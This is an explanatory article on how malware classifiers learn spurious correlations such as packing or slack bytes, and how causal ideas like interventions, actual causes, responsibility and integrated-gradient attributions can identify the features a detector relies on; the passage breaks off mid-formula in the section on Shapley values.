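# Using causal feature identification to find spurious correlations that models exploit and adversaries could manipulate

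## Malware classifiers and the spurious correlations they learn

Malware is software written to harm the people whose computers run it. One example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. A malware classifier is a statistical model that scores how likely a program file is to be malicious.

Antivirus companies long relied on signatures, which are fingerprints of malware that someone has already analysed. Signatures miss new malware, and there is a lot of it. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) cites figures showing that VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through about 70 antivirus products, was receiving over 680,000 new samples a day.

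Malware classifiers generalise from examples. Developers collect programs labelled malicious or benign, describe each by a list of measurements called features, and fit a model that predicts the label from them. They usually don't specify which features should matter. If files with some incidental property are more often malicious in the collection, the model can use that property, and its measured accuracy will rise.

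### Training and testing

The dataset in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of current practice. It covers about 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The labels come from antivirus products, which re-scan each file at least 30 days later so that they have time to add detections for new malware. A file counts as benign if no product flags it on the re-scan, and as malicious if five or more unrelated products do. Joyce and colleagues discarded the files in between.

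Labelling by hand would be more trustworthy but is too slow at this scale. An experienced analyst needs hours to weeks to examine one program in detail, and skilled analysts may still disagree about its label (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*).

Joyce and colleagues represented each Windows file as 2,568 numbers. They trained a model that sums the outputs of many small decision trees on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the last 12 weeks. At a threshold where 1% of benign files raise a false alarm, the model caught 94.48% of the malware.

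They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. The model's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.9971 on the ordinary test set to 0.5722 on these files mixed with the benign test files. Part of the drop occurs because this measure falls when malware is rarer in the mix. But the model scored 0.8992 on 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data, even though these were rarer still among the same benign files. Rarity alone therefore cannot explain the drop, and the initially missed files are harder to detect, which the score on the ordinary test set does not show.

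### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis infers what a program does from its contents on disk. Dynamic analysis executes the program and monitors its actions.

Running a program shows its behaviour more clearly, but it takes more resources. The analyst needs a virtual machine (a simulated computer that the malware can safely damage), and malware often checks for signs of one and behaves differently if it finds them. Static analysis takes fewer resources and reaches a verdict before the program runs, which is why several antivirus companies have built products on it alone. But a file's contents can be a poor guide to its behaviour, especially when the author has disguised them. Raff and colleagues also describe a common evasion trick in which the author pads a program until it is too large to analyse easily.

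Some static classifiers use features that developers chose in advance, such as whether a certain string occurs or how random the bytes look. Aghakhani and colleagues extracted 56,543 such features per program. Other static classifiers, called end-to-end models, are neural networks that learn their own features from a file's raw bytes. Hand-chosen features at least provide a list of what the model could have used, whereas any part of the file can influence an end-to-end model's score.

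### What a program file contains

Windows programs use the Portable Executable format, or PE. The parts below matter most for what follows.

| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| DOS header | A remnant of the DOS operating system at the start of the file, kept for backward compatibility |
| PE header | The information Windows needs to load the program, such as the sizes and positions of memory regions |
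| Sections | The program's actual content, in blocks: code, data, and resources such as icons |
| Code section | The compiled instructions, usually in a section named .text |
| Slack bytes | Unused space between sections, left over because sections must start at fixed boundaries |
| Overlay | Any bytes appended after the last section, which the format allows |
| Digital certificate | Part of a signature that identifies who published the file |

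*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) treats the DOS header, the slack bytes and the overlay as irrelevant to whether a program is malicious, and the code section as the part that should count most. That is reasonable for the DOS header but less clear-cut for the overlay, because Aghakhani and colleagues built a tool that stores an entire encrypted program there, then decrypts and runs it. A feature's location in the file is therefore evidence about its relevance, but not conclusive evidence.

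Developers do include such regions in their models' inputs. The EMBER2024 features include every entry in the DOS header, the number of certificates, whether a certificate is self-signed, and the date of the most recent certificate.

Each Android app has a manifest, a file that declares, among other things, the permissions the app wants, such as permission to send text messages. The app's code contains API calls, which are requests to the operating system for a service, such as sending the message or reading the device's identity number. The code often also contains web addresses that the app may contact. In *Drebin* (2014), Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues collected all of these as about 545,000 distinct strings and described each app by a list of ones and zeros recording which strings it contains.

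Drebin's model is simple enough to write down. Training gives every string *s* a weight *w*ₛ, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of the strings present in it:

f(x) = Σ *w*ₛ, over all strings *s* in app *x*

If the sum exceeds a threshold, Drebin reports malware. A string with a negative weight lowers the score wherever it occurs, even in a malicious app. This representation is still in use. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark for tracking how Android malware changes over time, records permissions, suspicious API calls and network addresses in the same yes-or-no form, though it filters 501,525 features down to 2,390 by dropping those that barely vary between apps.

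### Packing

Packing compresses or encrypts a program's contents so that they are restored only when the program runs. The simplest packed files contain a short unpacking routine and a block of scrambled data. The routine runs first, rebuilds the original program in memory and jumps to it. More elaborate packers use several layers, and the most elaborate expose only a fragment of the original program at a time, sometimes a single instruction.

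Packing is a serious obstacle for a static classifier. The code section may hold little except the unpacking routine, the list of imported system functions may shrink or change, and the bytes look more random. However, Aghakhani and colleagues found that common packers leave traces of the original file, such as parts of its headers and resources, and that a classifier can exploit these traces even when they have no necessary link to what the program does.

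Malware authors pack their programs to hide from scanners, but legitimate companies also pack theirs. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) explains that companies do this to hinder competitors from reverse engineering their programs, to delay pirated copies, or to make the download smaller. In files that a security vendor had gathered from its customers over three years, Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in about 75% of the malicious samples and as many as 50% of the benign ones. They regard these figures as lower bounds.

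### How a spurious correlation gets into the data

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the data but is unrelated to the task. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2022) gives the example of a network-attack detector trained on attacks that came largely from one region of the network. The model may learn to recognise a range of IP addresses while learning little about attacks.

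*UNMASK* (2026), which looks for such correlations in text classifiers, gives a formal version. An attribute *a* goes with a label *y* in the training data when

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

In words, knowing that the attribute is present changes the probability of the label. This very broad condition holds for packing, but also for code that encrypts a victim's files, which a ransomware detector should use as evidence. The inequality detects correlation, but deciding whether the correlation is spurious requires knowledge of the task. *UNMASK* also separates the attributes that correlate with the label from the possibly smaller set that the trained model exploits. A model's reliance on a feature is the degree to which its output depends on that feature, and counting files in a dataset cannot measure it.

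Sampling bias, where the collected data misrepresent the files the classifier will be used on, is a common source of these correlations. Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 security papers and found it at least partly present in 90% of them. Suppose a team takes 1,000 malicious programs from a malware feed and 1,000 benign ones from a few clean office computers, where packed software is rare. The counts here are invented, but the packing rates in the last two rows follow the vendor data above.

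| Files | Packed | Not packed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Collected, malicious | 900 | 100 |
| Collected, benign | 100 | 900 |
| Met in use, malicious | 750 | 250 |
| Met in use, benign | 500 | 500 |

In the collected data, 900 of the 1,000 packed files are malicious, so the probability of malware given packing is 0.9, against 0.5 overall. A model that labeled files malicious only if they were packed would be right 90% of the time on this data. In use, the same rule would be right on 1,250 of 2,000 files, or 62.5%, and would flag half of all benign software as malicious. Packing is still associated with malware in use, but much more weakly, so the bias in the collected data exaggerated a real association. Such bias can also create an association where none exists.

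If a random fifth of the collected files is held back as a test set, about 90% of its malicious files and 10% of its benign files will be packed, as in training, and the rule will score about 90% again. A larger test set from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading score. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), which audits a fake-news dataset, adopts the definition by Geirhos and colleagues, in which a model relies on rules that succeed on benchmark data and fail when the distribution shifts.

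Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,956 unpacked benign programs and 3,956 packed malicious ones. It wrongly flagged 2.64% of unseen unpacked benign programs, compared with 23.40% of 12,647 packed benign programs. The model had evidently learned more than packing, or it would have flagged nearly all of the packed programs. When they repeated the experiment with programs they had packed themselves using nine well-known packers, a classifier trained without packed benign programs wrongly flagged 99.76% of them.

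Splitting the data by date, as Joyce and colleagues did, is a better test than a random split because it tests the model on newer malware. It does not help with quirks of the collection process that persist from month to month, and the labels can have such quirks too. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 harmless system programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, packed them with the commercial packer Themida, and sent them to VirusTotal. More than ten antivirus products flagged 564 of them. A dataset labeled from antivirus verdicts could list programs like these as malware in both its training and test portions, and a classifier that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct.

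### What an adversary adds

In most applications, a spurious correlation fails by accident. A model that depends on some detail of its current conditions may work well at first, then get worse when a hospital replaces its scanner or a company starts selling in another country.

Malware authors want to change a classifier's verdict without damaging their program's malicious function. Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection* that features that affect the verdict but have nothing to do with that function are ideal for this. Researchers used such features to fool a commercial engine made by the security company Cylance. After they copied strings from an online game into malicious files, the engine rated malware such as the ransomware WannaCry as benign.

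The usual accuracy figure is much less informative for malware classifiers, because a correlation that holds for 99% of existing files offers little protection if the author of the next file can make it one of the other 1%. Arp, Quiring and colleagues therefore recommend that most evaluations assume an adversary who studies the particular detector and adapts to it.

Not every spurious feature is equally easy to exploit, though. Adding unused strings costs almost nothing, while a valid signature from a well-known publisher may require stealing that publisher's signing key. Some features that do belong to the task are also easy to disguise. So a suspect feature raises three questions, and an answer to one does not supply the others:

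1. Does the feature cause the prediction? A causal feature is a property of the input whose change, with everything else held fixed, changes the model's output.
2. Does it belong to the task? A task-related feature has a connection with what the label means, as file-encrypting code has with ransomware.
3. Can an adversary change it? A manipulable feature is one that an adversary can alter at acceptable cost without losing what the program is meant to do.

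Packing is a difficult case. False alarms on packed benign software suggest that some classifiers respond to packing, but packed and unpacked files differ in many ways, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the cause. Packing may also be a relevant feature, since the 2020 survey notes that obfuscation may itself be a sign of malware. A malware author who stops packing to evade one detector also exposes the program's code to all the signature scanners that packing had blocked.

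## What it means for a feature to cause a prediction

An analyst who asks whether packing causes a malware verdict may be asking whether the model's output would change if someone changed only the packing-related features, or whether packing has a causal connection, outside the model, with a program being malicious. Experiments on the model can settle only the first question. The second depends on how people write malware and how researchers collect it.

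### Two causal questions

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) represents each feature with two variables: the true property of the object and the value that enters the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can overwrite the value without changing the object. Any resulting change in the output is an effect of that value, whatever the causal relations among the real properties, and even if the thing the model predicts is itself a cause of the features.

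*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the classic ice cream example to show that a feature can cause a model's prediction without causing the outcome being predicted. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings if someone types in a higher sales figure, even though ice cream does not cause drownings.

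A feature of a program can pass either test and fail the other:

| | Connected with what "malicious" means | Not connected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes the model's output | Code that encrypts the victim's files, in a detector that looks for such code | Empty space left by the compiler, in a network that reads raw bytes |
| Changing it leaves the model's output alone | The same encrypting code, in a detector that reads only headers and certificates | A compiler version that happens to be common in the collected malware, in a detector that gives it no weight |

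Perasso and colleagues examined two end-to-end networks on a small balanced dataset and found that such models rely on empty space, which reduces the influence of the compiled code. A detector that ignores encrypting code is easier to overlook, because it can still score well if ransomware headers happen to look unusual. Cheng and colleagues point out that two models can have the same test accuracy and respond to different features, so a developer can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of detector they have built.

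A connection with the label can also arise in several ways. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work through them with reviews:

- The text can cause the label, as when a detailed product review earns "helpful" votes.
- The label can cause the text, as when a film's star rating reflects an opinion that also shaped the wording.
- A common cause can influence both. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and also readier to mark reviews as helpful.
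- Selection can create the link. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will go with high ratings in that dataset.

Malware mostly resembles the star ratings, since the author's purpose comes first and shapes the file. The clean office computers in the earlier packing example are a case of selection. Correlations that arise from common causes or selection can change between datasets while the causal relations stay the same. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the example of reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi complaints. The dish helps predict the sentiment, but swapping one dish for the other would not change the reviewer's opinion, and the pattern could reverse in another set of reviews.

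Antivirus products usually supply the labels in malware datasets. The Themida experiment by Aghakhani and colleagues showed that packing can cause a program to be labeled malicious without making it any more harmful. The table therefore refers to the meaning of "malicious", not the label in the dataset.

There are conditions under which the model's behaviour does reveal causes in the world. Cheng and colleagues measure a feature's influence on a model by the difference

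P(y | Xᵢ = 1, x′) − P(y | Xᵢ = 0, x′)

where the model supplies both probabilities and x′ holds every other feature at its present value. They average this difference over a dataset and prove that the average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

- the statistical dependencies in the data match those implied by the true causal structure;
- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data precisely;
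- no relevant variable is missing;
- no feature is an effect of the outcome.

Malware detection fits the last two poorly. Malware authors pack programs to hide that they are malicious, so packing is partly an effect of the outcome. Static features also leave out much of what a program does when it runs. When a feature strongly influences a malware classifier's output, that is therefore good evidence of how the classifier works, but only weak evidence about malware itself.

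### Setting a feature and observing it

The definitions that follow are easiest to see on a small invented detector. It adds up points:

score = 3 × (no certificate) + 2 × (high entropy) + 2 × (process-writing import)

Each bracket is 1 if the file has the feature and 0 otherwise, and the detector flags the file if the score is 4 or more. Entropy measures how evenly a file's byte values are spread, from 0 to 8 bits per byte. *ViPER* (2026), which proposes a malware detector that takes packing into account, cites earlier work in which packed or encrypted sections consistently exceeded 7 bits. The import is a Windows function that writes into the memory of another running program. Debuggers need it, but malware also uses it to run its own code inside a program the user trusts.

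The files also have a fourth feature, an old compiler version, which carries no weight in the score. Suppose the detector scores 1,000 files and flags 200. The old compiler produced 160 of the flagged files and 80 of the other 800. Among files from the old compiler, the detector flags 160 out of 240:

P(flag | old compiler) = 160/240 ≈ 0.67

That is more than three times the overall rate of 0.20, so anyone looking at the verdicts alone could easily suspect the compiler version. Now suppose someone overwrites the compiler field in all 1,000 files so that it shows the old version, and runs the detector again. No score changes, and the detector flags the same 200 files:

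P(flag | do(old compiler)) = 200/1,000 = 0.20

The *do* is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the consequences follow. In a causal model, an equation normally determines each variable from its causes. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how an intervention replaces that equation with a fixed value, so the variable no longer depends on its usual causes but still affects other variables. Observing a value, by contrast, only selects the cases where it occurred without intervention, along with everything that tends to accompany it.

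*Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) warns against confusing conditional probabilities with interventional ones. Unlike an ordinary conditional probability, an interventional probability distinguishes a cause from an effect. The two are equal when the variable being intervened on has no causes of its own in the system.

For a model *f* with several inputs, Janzing and colleagues derive a simple formula. If an experimenter sets the features in a group T to the values x_T, the expected output is

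E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

The remaining features keep their usual joint distribution, as if the experimenter had pasted the values x_T into randomly drawn files. The observational version instead draws the remaining features only from files that already have those values. Some attribution scores can be nonzero for a feature the model ignores if they use the observational version. For a single file, the experimenter replaces one value, holds the others fixed and records the new output, so no averaging is needed.

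The same idea gives a precise meaning to a feature having no influence at all. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call a feature globally null for a model if some function *g* of the other features alone always gives the same output:

f(x) = g(x without feature j), for every possible input x

The compiler version meets this condition and the three scoring features do not. Raskutti and colleagues also define a local version of the condition, which only requires the output to stay constant near one input. A feature can therefore affect a model's output in general but not its output for a given file.

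A feature can also influence a model's output without adding information about the outcome. Suppose two features are always equal in the data and a model averages them, f = ½x₁ + ½x₂. Knowing x₁ adds nothing about the outcome once x₂ is known. But the model does use x₁, as Raskutti and colleagues show, because changing the input from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1. Intervening on the model's inputs reveals this dependence, but data in which the features are always equal cannot, because they never include (2, 0).

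### But-for causes and contingency sets

Three files show how the invented detector behaves:

| File | No certificate | High entropy | Process-writing import | Score | Verdict |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|---:|---|
| Packed malware | yes | yes | yes | 7 | Flag |
| Harmless packed program | yes | yes | no | 5 | Flag |
| Signed, unpacked malware | no | no | yes | 2 | Miss |

The simplest definition of a cause is the but-for test, under which a feature causes a verdict if changing that feature alone would have changed the verdict. No feature of the packed malware passes this test. Adding a certificate lowers the score to 4, and either lowering the entropy or removing the import lowers it to 5, but the detector still flags the file each time. If but-for causes were the only kind, none of the features that produced the verdict would count as a cause.

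Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare a candidate who wins an election 6–5 with one who wins 11–0. In the 6–5 election, each vote for the winner is a but-for cause, because changing it would reverse the result. In the 11–0 election, no single vote is a but-for cause, yet it would be odd to conclude that the votes did not cause the victory.

Building on a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, their solution is to test each vote under a contingency. If five of the winner's other supporters had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5 and the vote being tested would have been decisive, so it is an actual cause of the landslide.

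For a classifier, a feature's present value is an actual cause of the verdict if there is a set of other features, called a contingency set and written Γ, such that

1. changing the features in Γ alone leaves the verdict as it was, and
2. changing the feature in question as well reverses it.

For the packed malware, high entropy can serve as the contingency set for the missing certificate. Lowering the entropy leaves a score of 5, so the detector still flags the file. Adding a certificate as well reduces the score to 2, and the detector clears the file. The missing certificate is therefore an actual cause. The same steps show that the other two features are also actual causes, because changing any two features brings the score below 4.

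Responsibility turns the size of the contingency set into a number:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + size of the smallest contingency set)

A feature that is not an actual cause has responsibility 0, and a but-for cause has responsibility 1 because it needs no other changes. In the 11–0 election, each voter has responsibility 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6. For the packed malware, each of the three features has responsibility 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The compiler version has responsibility 0 because no combination of other changes would make it decisive.

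The missing certificate is worth 3 points and each of the others only 2, but all three features have equal responsibility. Any two reach the threshold and no single one does, so the detector gives the same verdicts as a two-out-of-three vote. Different weights can make responsibilities unequal. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) discusses a model that answers yes when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. When all three features are present, the sum is 0.6. Removing x₁ alone changes the answer, so x₁ has responsibility 1. Removing x₂ changes the answer only if x₃ is also removed, so x₂ and x₃ each have responsibility 1/2.

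Halpern later revised the definition of an actual cause in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Under the revised definition, what people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes. For the packed malware, the missing certificate and the high entropy would together be a cause, but the missing certificate alone would not. The 1/2 comes from the number of changes needed to clear the file, which is two under either definition.

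Responsibility describes one verdict on one file. Bertossi (2026) stresses in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* that it is a local score and does not explain a classifier's overall behaviour. For the harmless packed program, for instance, the missing certificate has responsibility 1 because adding a certificate would leave only 2 points. The model applies the same rule to both files, but the missing certificate is more decisive for the harmless program because there is less other evidence against it.

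### Sufficient sets

But-for and actual causes concern what would have to change to reverse a verdict. A sufficient set is a group of features whose current values guarantee the verdict, whatever values the others take. In the invented detector, a missing certificate and high entropy are sufficient for a flag, because together they score 5 points and the import can only add more. This set is also minimal, meaning that neither feature is sufficient alone, since the missing certificate scores only 3 points and high entropy only 2.

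That sufficient set contains no sign of harm. A free program from a hobbyist who compresses it and doesn't pay for a certificate will match the set. ViPER cites a systematic evaluation of packing detectors that found a similar problem with entropy thresholds, because compressed archives, self-extracting installers and media files fall in the same high range as packed malware.

The signed malware shows the opposite error. Its import is the only one of the three features with much connection to harm, but it adds just 2 points, too few to trigger a flag by itself. A certificate and low entropy are together sufficient for the detector to clear any file, whatever it imports. Each is also a but-for cause of the miss, because the file would score 5 without the certificate and 4 with high entropy.

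*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the structural definition with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. High entropy passes this test on the packed malware because the sufficient pair above stops being sufficient without it, even though removing it would not change the verdict on this file.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues explain image classifications with sufficient sets. Their tool looks for a small group of pixels that preserves the classification when the rest of the image is masked. In their experiments, these groups averaged 3% to 5% of the image. Such an explanation can expose a bad rule quickly, because if a few background pixels are enough for the label "ladybug", the rule is bad whatever the other pixels contribute. But an input often has several minimal sufficient sets. The packed malware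 has three, and an analyst who stops after finding the missing certificate and the import would not learn that the detector also flags files with neither the import nor any other sign of harm.

### Redundant causes

If we change one feature of the packed malware at a time, the hypothetical detector's verdict never changes. This holds for the three features that produced the flag and for the compiler version, which had no part in it, so this test does not distinguish them.

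*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that research on neural networks has a systematic bias, because most causal methods change one component and measure the effect on the output. These methods can miss every cause when several are each enough for the same result. This is a considerable risk in malware detection, where one fact about a program often leaves several traces. A packed file may have high entropy, few readable strings and oddly named sections. If a model has learned all three, its prediction will change little when one is removed.

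A false negative of this kind can mislead a developer. Suppose a team checks whether entropy matters by removing it from the detector and rescoring its malware samples. The packed malware's score drops from 7 to 5 and it stays flagged, so the team may conclude that entropy is irrelevant. But the same change would have lowered the harmless packed program's score from 5 to 3 and cleared it, so entropy was decisive for that false alarm even though it was redundant for detecting the malware.

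A tester who can see the score avoids part of this problem. Adding a certificate to the packed malware lowers the score from 7 to 4, and changing either of the other features lowers it by 2, so the tester can see all three effects even though the verdict stays the same. Whether a feature is a but-for cause therefore depends on whether the tester is asking about the score or the verdict. However, some systems report only the verdict, and many classifiers report a probability, which may hardly change when the first of several redundant features is removed if it is already close to 1.

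The more general remedy is to change features in combination, but this soon requires a lot of computation. The 2,568 numbers that describe a file in EMBER2024 form about 3.3 million pairs and 2.8 billion triples. Bertossi notes that computing responsibility exactly is intractable even when every feature is binary, although it needs no access to the inside of the classifier. In practice, a team can therefore test only some combinations, and a feature that has no effect in those may still matter in another.

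### When features cannot change independently

The discussion so far assumes that an experimenter can change one feature without changing the others. Mothilal and colleagues state this assumption and leave dependent features to later work. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, call variables causally independent if setting some does not affect the values of the rest.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues defend the assumption for images. Neighbouring pixels correlate strongly because real objects have continuous surfaces, but painting over one pixel does not change the colour of another. A photograph with a patch over part of it is also still a valid image, like one in which an object partly blocks the subject. They accept that the assumption may fail for models that first translate an image into concepts.

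Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) point out in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that packing, the compiler and patterns common to a malware family shape many of a file's summary features at once. In two older datasets, EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, they found that byte frequencies, strings and entropy tend to vary together. In EMBER2024, the strongest links were among structural features such as headers, signatures and imports. Some pairs of these feature groups together provided up to about 0.20 bits of information about the prediction that neither group provided alone.

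They also prove that if two groups of features depend on each other, combining one group from one file with the other group from a second file produces a different distribution from that of real files. A model may receive the entropy of a packed program with the strings of an unpacked one, a combination absent from its training data. Its output may then be poor evidence of how it behaves on real programs.

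How serious this is depends on the question. An artificial combination of feature values is legitimate for finding out whether the model's formula uses a feature, because the intervention is meant to break the usual dependencies. Janzing and colleagues defend it on those grounds. But predicting the verdict on a program that someone has actually altered requires a combination that a program can have.

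The effect of high entropy on the signed malware, which has a score of 2, depends on how the entropy is raised. Setting the entropy to high while holding the import fixed raises the score to 4, so the detector flags the file. If the malware's author instead packs the program before signing it, the higher entropy adds 2 points, but packing also hides the import, which removes 2. The score stays at 2 and the detector still misses the file. Appending random bytes before signing would raise the entropy and leave the import visible, for a score of 4.

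Effects along a chain can cancel in this way even when each link is real. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolling towards a hiker causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but we would not say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Likewise, packing raises entropy and entropy can trigger a flag, but packing this program might not trigger one.

Dependence between features also changes which of them count as causes. Suppose a second detector flags any file that is packed or has high entropy, and a particular file has both properties. If the two could change independently, each would be redundant and have responsibility 1/2. Suppose instead that the entropy is high only because the file is packed. Unpacking the file then lowers its entropy too, so the detector no longer flags it, and packing is a but-for cause with responsibility 1. High entropy is not part of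 a cause, because lowering it alone does not clear the file and changing the packing alone does. Chockler and Halpern use an abstract case with this structure to show that a feature can be sufficient for an outcome without being part of any actual cause of it. They prove that this cannot happen when the variables are causally independent and some further assumptions hold.

Restricting which changes count helps keep the definitions useful. Chockler and Halpern's original work on responsibility describes a variant that excludes unreasonable contingencies, and Bertossi lets the analyst declare some features off limits. These restrictions can change a feature's responsibility. If the packed malware cannot work without its process-writing import, the missing certificate and the high entropy keep their responsibility of 1/2, because changing both still gets the file past the detector. If the malware's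 author cannot get a certificate either, entropy is the only feature left to change. Lowering it by unpacking the program leaves a score of 5, which is still too high to get past the detector, so entropy's responsibility falls to 0.

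## Finding candidate features: attribution methods and surrogate trees

A detector with thousands of features has too many combinations to test, so an analyst needs a shortlist. Attribution methods and surrogate trees are two common ways to get one. An attribution method scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. A surrogate tree is a small decision tree that imitates a complex model using rules people can read. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos et al., 2023), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, calls explanations of one prediction local and explanations of a whole model global. It found that developers who use explanation tools to check a model are mostly looking for spurious or faulty features.

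### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution for a neural network is the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as one input changes slightly. It fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one feature, x. The output equals x until x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. The same problem arises when a malware detector is almost certain, because small changes to its input barely affect its score.

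Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any signal. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the feature's average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the total change in the feature. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 1/2 × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

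With many features, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the scores roughly add up to that difference, and to use more points if they don't.

The choice of baseline matters because every score explains a difference from the baseline's output. A black image works for many image classifiers, but the equivalent for a program file is less obvious. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) considered two baselines for MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes. One was a file of zero bytes, which MalConv scores as 20% likely to be malware. The other was an empty file, which MalConv receives as a row of padding symbols that match no real byte. They chose the empty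 file because it produces no response from the network.

Using the zero-filled file as the baseline would also have hidden any effect of slack space, which compilers often fill with zeros. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any byte that equals the baseline scores exactly zero, whatever its effect on the model.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such results fix the type of method and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still rests on assumptions.

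### Attribution by region of the file

Perasso and colleagues used integrated gradients to measure how much attribution falls on parts of a program that should not matter. Their dataset had 210 malicious programs, 30 from each of seven families such as ransomware and keyloggers, and 210 benign programs from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation.

They examined MalConv and a deeper network called BBDNN, both already trained on EMBER, a predecessor of EMBER2024. MalConv reads the first 1 MB of a file, and BBDNN only the first 100 KB. The baseline was the empty file, with 50 points along the line. Their algorithm works as follows:

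1. Compute integrated gradients for every byte of a file.
2. Square the attributions and add up the squares within the DOS header, the slack bytes, the overlay and the code section.
3. Divide each sum by the total for the whole file, which gives each region a share between 0 and 1.
4. Average each region's share over all the files.
5. Subtract the shares of the DOS header, slack bytes and overlay from the share of the code.

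Malware authors often rename or remove the .text section, so the algorithm treats the first executable section as the code. A positive final score means the code received more squared attribution than the three supposedly irrelevant regions combined. The last column below shows the result of applying step 5 to each row separately.

| Network | Files | DOS header | Slack bytes | Code | Overlay | Score for this class |
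|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MalConv | Benign | 0.0493 | 0.2567 | 0.5388 | 0 | 0.233 |
| MalConv | Malicious | 0.0705 | 0.0911 | 0.5111 | 0 | 0.350 |
| BBDNN | Benign | 0.0228 | 0.4082 | 0.4802 | 0 | 0.049 |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 0.0273 | 0.1117 | 0.5529 | 0 | 0.414 |

Perasso and colleagues publish one score per network, 0.2939 for MalConv and 0.2502 for BBDNN, and describe the two as largely similar. The scores by class are not similar at all. BBDNN does better than MalConv on malicious files, 0.41 against 0.35, but much worse on benign ones, 0.05 against 0.23. In benign programs, BBDNN's slack bytes receive 85% as much squared attribution as the code does. A developer who compared only the averages would not know that the problem is concentrated there. (The published scores are also slightly higher than the plain means of the two classes, 0.291 and 0.232. The paper does not explain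 why, and the classes are the same size.)

Truncation may explain the zero attributions for the overlay. The overlay comes at the end of a file, and most of the samples were longer than 1 MB. A region that a network never receives cannot get any attribution, so the zeros are not evidence that either network would ignore an overlay in a shorter file.

The score also does not correct for size, so a large code section can receive a large share even if the network responds no more strongly to it, per byte, than to the rest of the file. Squaring removes the sign, which would have shown whether the slack bytes pushed the output towards "benign" or "malicious". The four regions account for only about two-thirds of the squared attribution on malicious files. The score omits the rest, which falls on parts such as the PE header, where Demetrio and colleagues had already found large attributions in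 MalConv.

The benign programs also come from a single Windows installation, so their high slack shares may partly reflect how Microsoft builds its software. Slack space is therefore a good candidate for a spurious feature, particularly in BBDNN, but the experiment did not test how changing the slack bytes would affect the networks' outputs.

### Shapley values

Integrated gradients needs a model with useful gradients, which rules out the tree-based detectors common in malware research. SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, works with any model. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. A feature's score is the average change in output when that feature joins the others, over every possible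 order of joining:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

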